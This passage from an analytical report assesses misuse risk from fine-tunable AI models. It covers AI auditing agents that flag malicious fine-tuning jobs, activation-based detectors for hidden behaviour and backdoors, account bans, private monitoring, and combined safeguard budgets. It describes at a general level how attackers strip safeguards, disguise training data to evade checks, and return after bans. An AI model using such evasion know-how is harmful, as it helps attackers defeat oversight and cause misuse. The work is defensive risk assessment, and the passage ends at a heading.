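But the provider has the customer's training data, and an attacker who wants the model to respond to a condition usually has to put some sign of that condition in the uploaded file. A tester can read the file, guess the condition and try it on the tuned model. Doing this by hand for every job would be expensive, so researchers have tried having an AI system do it.

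### The auditing-agent experiment

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a language model agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs on its own. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole file, and ask the original and tuned models the same question. It could also write and run code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its fixed form or adapted to the job. At the end of each audit, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers flagged any job that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

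Researchers audited 13 models that they had tuned through OpenAI's service from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, at an average cost of $120 per job. Eight were malicious models that copied published attacks, and all eight had got past the existing defences. The researchers included only attacks they had confirmed to work, so OpenAI's checks may still stop others, but in 2025 someone could get past them by copying published research.

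The other five jobs were legitimate and used general instructions, examples of helpful answers, data on proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of legitimate ones per set. The table shows the share of malicious audits that the agent flagged at three false-positive rates.

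| Tools available to the agent | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark alone | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questioning both models alone | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data alone | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questioning and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
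| The same, plus the summary and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The fixed benchmark, which is the closest of these to the checks OpenAI and Microsoft describe, caught about a fifth of the malicious jobs at a 1% false-positive rate. Reading the training data did slightly better. The best set of tools, which let the agent form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model, caught more than half. In one audit, a malicious GPT-4.1 model gave harmful answers to under 1% of the benchmark's requests in an ordinary test and to 31% when the agent adapted the test to what it had read in the training data.

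The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it depends on allowing a 1% false-positive rate, which is one wrongly flagged audit among the 100 audits of legitimate models. With no false positives allowed, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%. Without the ability to run code, detection fell from 56.2% to 4.2% at the 1% rate but barely changed at the 5% rate. The large drop at 1% therefore probably comes from a few legitimate audits with high scores rather than from losing the ability to run code.

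One wrong flag in 100 audits is also consistent with a wide range of true rates. If the audits were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.03% to 5.4%. They weren't independent, because the agent examined the same five legitimate models repeatedly. A service with thousands of customers will also receive many kinds of job that those five don't resemble.

Some of the high scores for legitimate models were reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully, and the agent flagged the protein data as teaching false medical information. "Legitimate" describes the customer's intentions, and an honest customer can still produce a model with weaker safeguards. A provider might want to block such a model, in which case the study's false-positive rate overstates how often the check was wrong.

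Egler and colleagues got a steadier result by having a second agent review ten separate audits, investigate further and give a final score. With only the training data and questioning as tools, this raised detection at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Allowing 5% false positives increased detection only to 55.8%, so the method is much less sensitive to the provider's choice of threshold. The 49.4% is therefore more trustworthy than the earlier result, although it comes from the same five legitimate models.

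One audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1. Ten audits and a review would cost somewhat more than $10, or around a tenth of the average training fee. A provider could afford that for a $120 job but might not pay it for a $5 one.

The choice of auditor also mattered. At a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% when it had the training data and could question the model, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may do much better, which would make the 2025 figures too pessimistic. But the researchers avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider that wants to use its best model as an auditor may first need a version that doesn't refuse harmful text.

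All 13 jobs used supervised fine-tuning, but the method Microsoft offers for o4-mini and GPT-5 is reinforcement fine-tuning. The study therefore doesn't provide a detection rate for the most capable models that customers can tune. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the auditor would also have to work out what the grader rewards.

### How many flags would be right

Detection and false-positive rates don't tell a provider how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how many jobs are malicious to begin with. Suppose a service receives 100,000 jobs a year, of which one in 1,000 is malicious, and uses an auditor with the best result from the experiment:

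- Of the 100 malicious jobs, it catches 56 and misses 44.
- Of the 99,900 legitimate jobs, it wrongly flags 999.

Of the auditor's 1,055 flags, 56 are correct, or about one in 19. Nobody has published the true share of malicious jobs on a commercial service, so the table shows the same calculation for three possible shares.

| Share of jobs that are malicious | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
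|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 438 | 990 | About 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 44 | 999 | About 1 in 19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | About 1 in 180 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between rows, because almost all jobs are legitimate in every row. As attacks become rarer, a flag from the same auditor becomes weaker evidence against a customer. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, which the experiment can't rule out, the middle row would have nearly 5,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 90 would be correct.

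### Automatic blocking and human review

A provider that blocked every flagged model automatically would turn away about 1,000 honest customers a year to stop 56 malicious jobs. That might be acceptable for severe harms, particularly if customers could appeal. A flag alone would be a poor basis for closing accounts, since 18 of every 19 accounts closed would belong to honest customers.

Letting customers resubmit would not solve this. The agent's scores varied between audits of the same model, so an honest customer might pass on the second attempt, but so might an attacker. A provider can reduce this problem by combining the scores from all audits of a model, as the second agent did, instead of accepting the latest score.

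Human review looks more practical. If each flag took two hours to review, an invented figure, 1,055 flags would take 2,110 hours, a little more than one person's working year. The agent also explains its score and lists its evidence, which gives the reviewer a starting point. However, reviewers would have to read customers' private training data, and seeing 18 honest jobs for every malicious one may lead them to approve flagged jobs without much thought.

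Reviewers can clear honest customers, but they can't catch the 44 malicious jobs that the auditor never flagged. To catch more, the provider would have to lower the threshold for flagging a job. In the experiment, allowing a 5% false-positive rate instead of 1% raised detection from 56.2% to 60.1%. At the 5% rate, total review time would rise to about 10,000 hours, and the provider would catch four more malicious jobs.

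The average also combines attacks that the agent caught at different rates. It caught each of the eight kinds at least some of the time, but missed one more often than the rest. A capable attacker won't choose among the eight at random, and may try another kind. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

An assessor should therefore not reduce the starting budget by 56%, or by any fixed percentage, because of a check like this. A skilled attacker who wants to remove safeguards can look for a method that the check rarely catches, at a small cost relative to a seven-figure budget. As with data screening, the assessor should still assume this attacker has a helpful-only model and credit the check only with stopping less careful attackers.

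To justify a reduction for the stronger attacker, a provider would need to let outside testers attack the check, as with its data screen, and report the detection rate for each kind of attack. It would also need to measure the check's false-positive rate on hundreds of different legitimate jobs.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A provider can also compare the tuned model's activations, the hidden states that DataShield uses to score training data, with those of the original model. This can reveal a change from training that the model's answers don't yet show.

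*CANARY* (Parekh, June 2026) presents a method of this kind. The provider first trains a sparse autoencoder on the original model. This small network breaks the activations into separate features, some related to style and others to meaning. The provider then runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, takes the difference between their activations at a middle layer, and discards the features that mostly reflect writing style. Each prompt's score is the squared size of what remains. The provider flags the fine-tuned model if its average score is far above that of a harmless fine-tune.

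Parekh tested CANARY by mixing made-up harmful medical advice into harmless medical examples. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, CANARY separated contaminated models from clean ones at every level tested, from 1% to 20% harmful examples. A method that looked for harm in the models' answers found nothing below 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text didn't trigger CANARY, which suggests it responds to harmful content and not to every change from training.

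The results were weaker elsewhere. Parekh reports them as the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated model scores higher than a clean one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At 5% contamination, three of four small models reached at least 0.95, but the fourth, with 1.7 billion weights, reached only about 0.82. In the abstract, Parekh claims perfect separation at 1% across all four models, but the detailed 1% experiment covers only the Qwen model.

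Restricting training with LoRA also reduced the score on the Qwen model to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that the restriction also limits how much lasting harm an attacker can train into a model, but LoRA barely weakened Feng and colleagues' reinforcement attack on a larger model. A provider that uses LoRA to save compute could therefore make this kind of check less reliable without making the attack much harder.

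Parekh set CANARY's alarm two standard deviations above the average score for clean models, which gives a calculated false-positive rate below 2.5% if the scores follow a bell curve. At 2.5%, the service with 99,900 legitimate jobs would have about 2,500 false alarms. Even if CANARY caught all 100 malicious jobs, only about one flag in 26 would be correct. The largest model tested had 2 billion weights, and Parekh names models with 70 billion or more as the most important open problem.

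Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. They train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the condition that triggers it. An auditor then reads the prompts with the largest differences.

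They tried this on open models, mostly with around 7 billion weights, using 518 groups of ten prompts. A score of 1 means the method put the most relevant groups at the top of its list in the ideal order. On eight models with planted conditions, the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. But they had added a few groups close to the conditions by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A provider also can't use a ranking to decide which models to block. It would be most useful to a reviewer who already has a reason to look at a model.

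*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods that read weights, activations or outputs. None held up against both evasion techniques the researchers tried. They used versions of one open model with 4 billion weights. The best method put a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten results in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers already knew which word to look for, which an auditor wouldn't know.

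They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected ordinary fine-tuning. A provider should include controls like these when it measures false positives, since almost all of its customers do ordinary fine-tuning.

These methods assume an auditor who has the tuned model but not the training data. A hosted provider has the tuned model, the training data and the original model, so it could combine activation methods with an agent that reads the training data. Egler and colleagues expect internal methods to improve detection, but they tested their agent without these methods. Until someone tests the combination on a large model with realistic customer jobs, an assessor has no figure to put in the budget.

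A provider that develops a better check can also run it on models that already passed, because the provider still has their weights. A false alarm does more harm at that stage, since an honest customer may have built a product on the model, so the provider should have a person review each flag before withdrawing a model.

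## Judging account checks and bans

Once a tuned model has passed its safety check, the provider has to watch what the customer does with it and close the account if the use is harmful. How much this hinders an attacker depends on how soon the provider notices and how easily the attacker can get another account.

### What a ban takes away

A ban takes away the attacker's tuned model as well as the account, because the provider keeps the weights. A provider can't take back an open-weight model in this way. The ban also cuts off everyone who reaches the tuned model through that account, including anyone who bought access from the attacker.

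A ban is a bigger setback for a fine-tuning attacker than for someone who only sends prompts. That person can open another account and use the same model, but the attacker loses the tuned model and has to pay for the training again and get a new job past the data screen and the finished-model check. An attacker who had run ten $50,000 jobs to teach a model a skill would lose $500,000 of work.

Providers can act before they have proof of harm. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow the company to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Customers can appeal.

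A ban doesn't take away the answers an attacker already has, so someone who wanted only one set of instructions loses little when the account is closed. An attacker can also train another model on the saved answers, a technique called distillation, and keep using that model after the ban. OpenAI warns in its policies that this "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". The new model would probably be weaker than the original, and training it takes a lot of answers, so an early ban would hinder this attacker more than one who needed a single document.

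### How soon a provider notices

Providers' misuse reports give some idea of how long attackers keep their access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. They used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so three weeks may not be typical.

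In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. It attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had used "hundreds" of accounts, so those averaged at least 3,400 each. An attacker whose tuned model had stopped refusing could get a great deal of harmful help from 3,400 answers.

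These averages may make Anthropic look slower than it was. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. So some accounts may have stayed open while Anthropic investigated.

Many of the signs that exposed these campaigns came from their size. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, pointed to accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and to large numbers of new accounts appearing at once. An attacker who asks one tuned model a few hundred questions shows none of these signs, so the provider has to recognise the harm from the questions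 and answers themselves.

OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to find possible violations, then assesses the accounts and conversations they flag. It said in 2024 that it also monitored the use of tuned models. A provider could reasonably watch tuned models more closely than ordinary ones, especially a model that only just passed its safety check, so an assessor should ask whether the provider does.

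The number of bans is a poor measure of how well monitoring works. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The increase could mean better detection, more abuse or the same people opening more accounts. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as using Claude from an unsupported country. It doesn't report how many abusive accounts it missed, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate.

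The appeals at least show that some bans were mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. A year earlier it reversed about 3%. Neither share is a false-positive rate, because most banned users never appealed and many of them may have had no case.

As with data screening, paid testers could produce a much better figure by misusing tuned models and counting the harmful answers they get before they lose access.

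### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider deletes their prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers as Zero Data Retention. Its safety systems still check each exchange separately, as it happens.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported an example of what such checks miss, given by Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may suggest a planned attack.

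In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to close this gap. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer's data stays on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act. OpenAI's staff can't read the exchanges, even after an alert.

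This could shorten the time a tuned model stays in an attacker's hands, but it makes human review harder. If malicious use is rare, most alerts will be false alarms, and a reviewer who can't read the exchanges will have little basis for telling them from real ones. OpenAI lets customers share the content to clear themselves. An attacker would presumably decline, but so might a hospital with confidential records. OpenAI would then have to ban some honest customers or leave some attackers alone.

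The customer can also investigate alerts in its own records. This works well if the attacker is one employee or an outsider with a stolen key, because the customer wants to find them too. If the customer is the attacker, it holds the only readable evidence against itself.

OpenAI says that checking single exchanges can miss coordination across accounts, among other risks. In its announcement, it doesn't explain whether the new system can connect accounts that belong to different customers who each hold their own data, and it doesn't mention tuned models. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that works on privacy infrastructure, listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for designs of this kind.

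Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the system works as OpenAI describes. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considered the design feasible but hard to verify. Gogia pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping some record of it. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September 2026. Until an assessor has seen test results, Private Safety Processing shouldn't reduce the assumed attacker budget.

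Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A small group of approved reviewers can read the data, and Anthropic logs every session. It has since moved to relax the rule for some businesses. The rule covered only Anthropic's most capable models, not the much older Claude 3 Haiku, which was the only Claude model customers could fine-tune in late 2025.

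An assessor should ask how many customers with fine-tuning access have a no-retention agreement. Providers grant these agreements only to customers they approve, so a newcomer with a stolen credit card is unlikely to get one. For an attacker inside an approved company, the assessor should assume that monitoring checks each exchange separately.

### What a replacement account costs

A ban achieves little if the attacker can return the next day. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

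Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 servers that pool AI accounts and pass on requests from many users. The AI provider sees only the server, not who the users are or where they are. One widely used relay program listed 26 commercial sponsors, of which 15 sold access to AI models and two sold accounts. Team Cymru believes the account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials.

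OpenAI has had similar trouble keeping people out. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts, both probably run from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer its models. Both groups had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get in. An earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), says that a likely Russian influence operation had come back.

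All of this evidence concerns people who only send prompts. Accounts that can fine-tune models are harder to get at OpenAI, which has closed fine-tuning to new organisations. An attacker who moves to another provider after a ban can't take the tuned model along and has to tune one of that provider's models instead.

Identity checks, if the provider makes them, further raise the price of a replacement account. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began relying on automated and manual monitoring. It has since brought back some advance approval, and from 20 November 2026 anyone who runs a service that gives others direct access to its models needs its permission. This rule gives OpenAI clear grounds to ban relay operators but doesn't help it find them.

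Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. In 2026 it also began verifying the identities of some users who wanted certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page on the text-comparison site Diffchecker, titled *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Fine-tuning would be a sensible capability to put behind such a check, since relatively few customers use it and they already expect to wait for the result.

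A stolen key defeats an identity check because the provider verified the victim, not the thief. The thief also spends the victim's money and, if the key permits training, uses the victim's eligibility for fine-tuning. Providers can limit this by requiring a verified person to log in again before each fine-tuning job. An assessor who gives credit for identity checks should find out whether a key alone is enough to start a job.

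### The expected cost of getting through

An assessor can combine the price of accounts with the detection rate to estimate what an attacker pays, on average, for one tuned model that gets through. If each attempt uses up one account and one training fee, and each has the same chance of success:

expected cost = (account cost + job cost) ÷ chance that an attempt gets through

With the 56% detection rate from the auditing-agent experiment, the chance of a job going undetected is 44%. For a $50 job and a $100 account, the expected cost of an undetected job is $150 ÷ 0.44, or about $340. If the attacker needs a vetted identity that costs $5,000, the expected cost is $5,050 ÷ 0.44, or about $11,500. Both account prices are invented, and an assessor would need to replace them with evidence from the provider's fraud team.

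The formula assumes that the provider closes the account after every detected job, but OpenAI and Microsoft let the customer try again. The table shows how much the ban adds.

| Account price | Provider bans after each detected job | Provider lets the customer try again |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | About $340 | About $214 |
| $5,000 | About $11,500 | About $5,100 |

Banning after a single flag more than doubles the attacker's cost when accounts are expensive. But most flags would be false alarms, so a provider would probably ban only after human review or repeated flags. Either choice moves the attacker's cost towards the right-hand column.

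All four figures are small compared with a seven-figure starting budget. At a 56% detection rate, each attempt would have to cost $440,000 for attackers to spend an average of $1 million per success. At $5,000 per vetted identity, five attempts would cost about $25,000 and give an attacker a 94% chance of at least one success.

As with data screening, real attempts aren't independent, so the true cost could be higher or lower. Attackers learn from failed jobs, but the provider learns too, and may link a new account to an old one through a payment card or a familiar file. The cost also depends on the attacker's method. If a check catches 12% of attempts with one method and every attempt with another, its average detection rate is 56% when attackers use the two equally often. With $100 accounts, an attacker using the first method would pay about $170 on average, while one who used only the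 second would never succeed.

### Bans and the length of the attack

The expected cost covers one working model, which the attacker keeps until the provider notices. An attacker who needs the model for longer has to pay again after each ban. The table uses the figures above to show the cost of keeping a tuned model available for a year if each model lasts three weeks, which is how long criminals used the stolen key, or two days, which is an invented figure.

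| Time before each ban | With $100 accounts | With $5,000 vetted identities |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | About $5,900 | About $200,000 |
| Two days | About $62,000 | About $2.1 million |

Only the last combination would exhaust a $1 million budget. It would also require more than 400 identities in a year, so an attacker might run out of people to impersonate before running out of money. Neither vetting nor quick detection is enough alone, at least at these prices.

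Bans therefore mostly raise the cost of each attempt and shorten the attacker's use of the model. That matters for people running scams or propaganda, who need a working model every day and earn little from each answer. It may also matter for a small group that wants help throughout months of laboratory work, since each ban interrupts the project and forces the group to start again with another account. The assessor could assume fewer months of access for such a group if the provider has measured how soon it bans testers who behave the same way.

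Bans matter even more for an attacker who wants to add a capability over many jobs, because one ban destroys all the training so far. But the provider has to notice that the training is dangerous, and the published checks don't test for specialist skills. Until they do, an assessor can't assume a ban will come before the last job.

A ban comes too late to stop an attacker who needs only a few answers, unless the provider notices the first harmful exchange. Klein said stopping fraudulent access completely was very hard but slowing it down was worthwhile. Slowing an attacker down doesn't help much if the harm takes an afternoon, so the assessor should leave this attacker's budget unchanged.

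## Combining the limits into one assumed budget

Data screens, training caps, checks on the finished model and bans each hinder some attackers and barely affect others. An assessor has to decide what one attacker facing all of them at once could do to the model. Researchers have approached this in two seemingly incompatible ways. Some assume that every safeguard on a tunable model will fail, while others count the combined effect of several imperfect safeguards.

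### The case for assuming total failure

In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), FAR.AI reported that removing a closed model's safeguards costs about $50. The researchers concluded that a company releasing a fine-tunable model is also releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable and can be used for any malicious purpose within its abilities. They want developers to test such models extensively for dangerous capabilities and to write an assurance case, which is a formal argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. They consider such a failure likely.

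They reason that the provider has to stop every way of disguising harmful training, while an attacker needs to find only one. Murphy and colleagues also found some newer models easier to attack than older ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to fade with new releases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) extends the argument to policy, holding that restricting downloadable models leaves the weakness in place because the same attack works wherever a company sells fine-tuning.

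The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. Murphy and colleagues scored each tuned model on whether it answered 60 harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. They acknowledge that these scores don't show whether the answers were correct, or how capable the model would be at a sophisticated attack. The scores also don't show how long an attacker could use the model before the provider cut off access. OpenAI and Amazon screened uploads at the time of the tests, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The experiment therefore didn't test a service that combines vetted customers, human review and close monitoring.

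### The case for crediting layers

The best argument on the other side is that removing a model's refusals removes only one of the provider's controls. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that act while a model is running, sorts them by whether a fine-tuner can reach them. Behaviour trained into the weights is directly vulnerable. A separate moderation classifier, per-account usage limits and account suspension are out of reach unless the attacker also controls the platform. These last three controls don't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model.

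OpenAI's published approach relies on this kind of reasoning. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) judges the likelihood of severe harm with "threat models that take our safeguards into account". That wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. The post is mostly about containing OpenAI's own models, though the logic also applies to customers.

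*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn this reasoning into a number. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers a hypothetical model that would be dangerous without safeguards, and novice attackers with less than $30,000.

The developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. Testers keep their accounts throughout, but each time the provider would have banned them, the developer adds to their total the time needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts then estimate how long novices would persist, and the developer calculates how many would give up.

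The central equation delays the attacker's progress by the time spent getting past safeguards:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests answered so far, *Q* is the number an unhindered attacker makes per day, and *E(r)* is the number of days spent evading safeguards to get those answers. The two *p* functions give the chance of success after a given number of days, with and without safeguards. In an invented example, an attacker needs 300 answers and can use 10 a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If evading safeguards takes a fifth of a day per answer, the project takes 90 days, and many novices would give up before finishing.

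The argument is stronger when a developer can revoke access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of all safeguards and found that, with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the danger threshold. A developer that could restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum site GreaterWrong, similarly suggests that when a developer can withdraw a model, small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse.

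In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, meaning the effort needed to break a system. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers would spend, which means safeguards don't have to be unbreakable.

### What fine-tuning does to the delay

Clymer and colleagues assume attackers who use prompts and so have to evade safeguards again and again. Fine-tuning can make this an occasional task, because a tuned model that has stopped refusing can answer request after request until the provider closes the account.

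If the model's own refusals caused all 60 days of delay in the example, fine-tuning would cut the delay to 10 days. The attacker would spend five days getting each tuned model past the checks and use it for three weeks before a ban, so 30 days of work would require two models. A separate classifier that examined every answer could restore some of the delay, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the classifier.

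Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A novice with $30,000 is a much weaker attacker than one with a seven-figure budget, so a safety case that assumes the novice doesn't cover the better-funded attacker.

### Keeping two budgets

The two positions conflict less when the assessor separates attacks by what the attacker wants to change. Murphy and colleagues are right that removing safeguards takes too few resources for the usual limits to stop it. Their "twin" has only the abilities the original model already had.

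Layers can meaningfully limit capability addition, because a cap on the whole chain of jobs or a ban partway through can cut the training short.

An assessor should therefore keep a budget for each goal:

1. For safeguard removal, assume the attacker has a helpful-only model. Allow a discount only if outside testers attacked all the limits together, adapted after each failure and still didn't get through. Even then, apply it only to attackers with fewer resources than the testers had.
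2. Test the helpful-only model. If it already crosses the danger threshold, no cap on training will help, because the attacker doesn't need to add anything.
3. If it stays below the threshold, write down the starting budget for capability addition, component by component. For each component, find the smallest total that any limit allows over all the attacker's jobs and accounts. The assumed budget is that total or the starting figure, whichever is lower.
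4. Train the helpful-only model with the assumed budget and test it again. Starting from the ordinary model would underestimate an attacker who removes the refusals first.

Using the smallest total in the third step prevents double counting. If one limit allows $100,000 of training on a model and another allows $400,000, the attacker can use $100,000. The $400,000 limit does not reduce the budget further, though it would matter if the $100,000 limit failed.

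### Why the discounts don't multiply

If three checks each let through half of all malicious jobs, multiplying the three shares gives an estimate that one in eight gets past them all. This estimate is correct only if a malicious job that passes one check is no more likely than any other malicious job to pass the next.

The table uses invented figures to show how large the error can be. In this example, the provider has tested each check equally often against a crude attack and a disguised one.

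| Check | Crude attack gets through | Disguised attack gets through | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screen | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| Finished-model check | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| Monitoring of use | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| All three | Under 0.001% | 94% | 47% |

The true average is 47%, almost four times the 12.5% that comes from multiplying the averages. An attacker who knows about the disguise gets through 94% of the time. At $150 an attempt, that attacker can expect to spend about $160 per success, compared with the $1,200 an assessor would calculate from the 12.5% figure.

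Real services may have the same weakness. Microsoft's data screen and finished-model check look for the same four kinds of harm, so a job that teaches a laboratory skill could pass both for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates defence in depth with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another only if the holes are in different places.

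When estimating the cost of jailbreaks, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts ten variations of one technique as little more than one jailbreak. An assessor should likewise count several similar defences as little more than one.

Limits combine better when they work in different ways. A cap on total training doesn't depend on what the data looks like, so disguising the data to get past the screen gives the attacker no extra compute. For checks that do depend on content, the provider should test them all together against each attack method and use the worst result.

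### One model on three services

Suppose a developer is assessing the risk that a new model will help with difficult laboratory work. The attacker has a starting budget of $1 million of compute. The helpful-only model is below the danger threshold but crosses it after the developer trains it further with about $300,000 of compute. The table compares three ways of offering the model, and asterisks mark invented figures.

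| | Open self-service | Vetted customers | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can train the model | Anyone with a payment card | Organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has checked | Nobody outside the company |
| Training cap | $50,000* per job, with no limit on further jobs | $100,000* over the whole chain of jobs | No jobs |
| Other limits | Automatic checks | Automatic checks, AI audits, human review and monitoring | None needed for training |
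| Model to test for safeguard removal | Helpful-only | Helpful-only | Helpful-only |
| Assumed compute for capability addition | $1,000,000* | $100,000* | $0 |
| Does the attacker reach the $300,000* needed? | Yes | No | No |

The self-service cap doesn't reduce the assumed compute budget, because the attacker can run 20 jobs in a row on the same model. The vetted service reduces it by 90%, entirely because of its cap on chained jobs. Vetting, audits and monitoring reduce the number of attackers and may expose one sooner, but they don't change how much training an admitted attacker could buy. The third service still needs the helpful-only test to cover attackers who use prompts.

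The next table changes one assumption at a time for the vetted service. Every figure is invented except the 56% detection rate, which comes from the auditing-agent experiment.

| Change | Assumed compute | Does the attacker reach the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | No |
| The starting budget is $3 million, not $1 million | $100,000 | No |
| Audits catch 20% of malicious jobs, not 56% | $100,000 | No |
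| The attacker controls five vetted accounts, not one | $100,000 | No |
| The model needs $80,000 of training, not $300,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| The cap applies to each job, not the whole chain | $1,000,000 | Yes |

What the cap counts has the largest effect on the budget, changing it by a factor of ten. It also affects the fourth row, because extra accounts increase the budget unless the provider counts by chain. If the open service refused to tune already tuned models, its attacker would be limited to $50,000, and it could earn a larger discount than the vetted service.

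The amount of training needed can reverse the conclusion, even though it doesn't change the budget. It is also the hardest figure to trust, because it depends on how well the developer's own staff train the model, and an attacker with a better method would need less training. The vetted service's threefold margin might be enough if several teams had tried to reach the threshold and got similar results.

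Fine-tuning limits don't help if the model crosses the threshold without further training. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model that finds and exploits security flaws. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Customers get that ability without fine-tuning, so protection depends heavily on whom OpenAI admits and how it monitors them. A training cap on such a model would not lower the assessed risk from abilities it already has.

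### The price of a jailbreak

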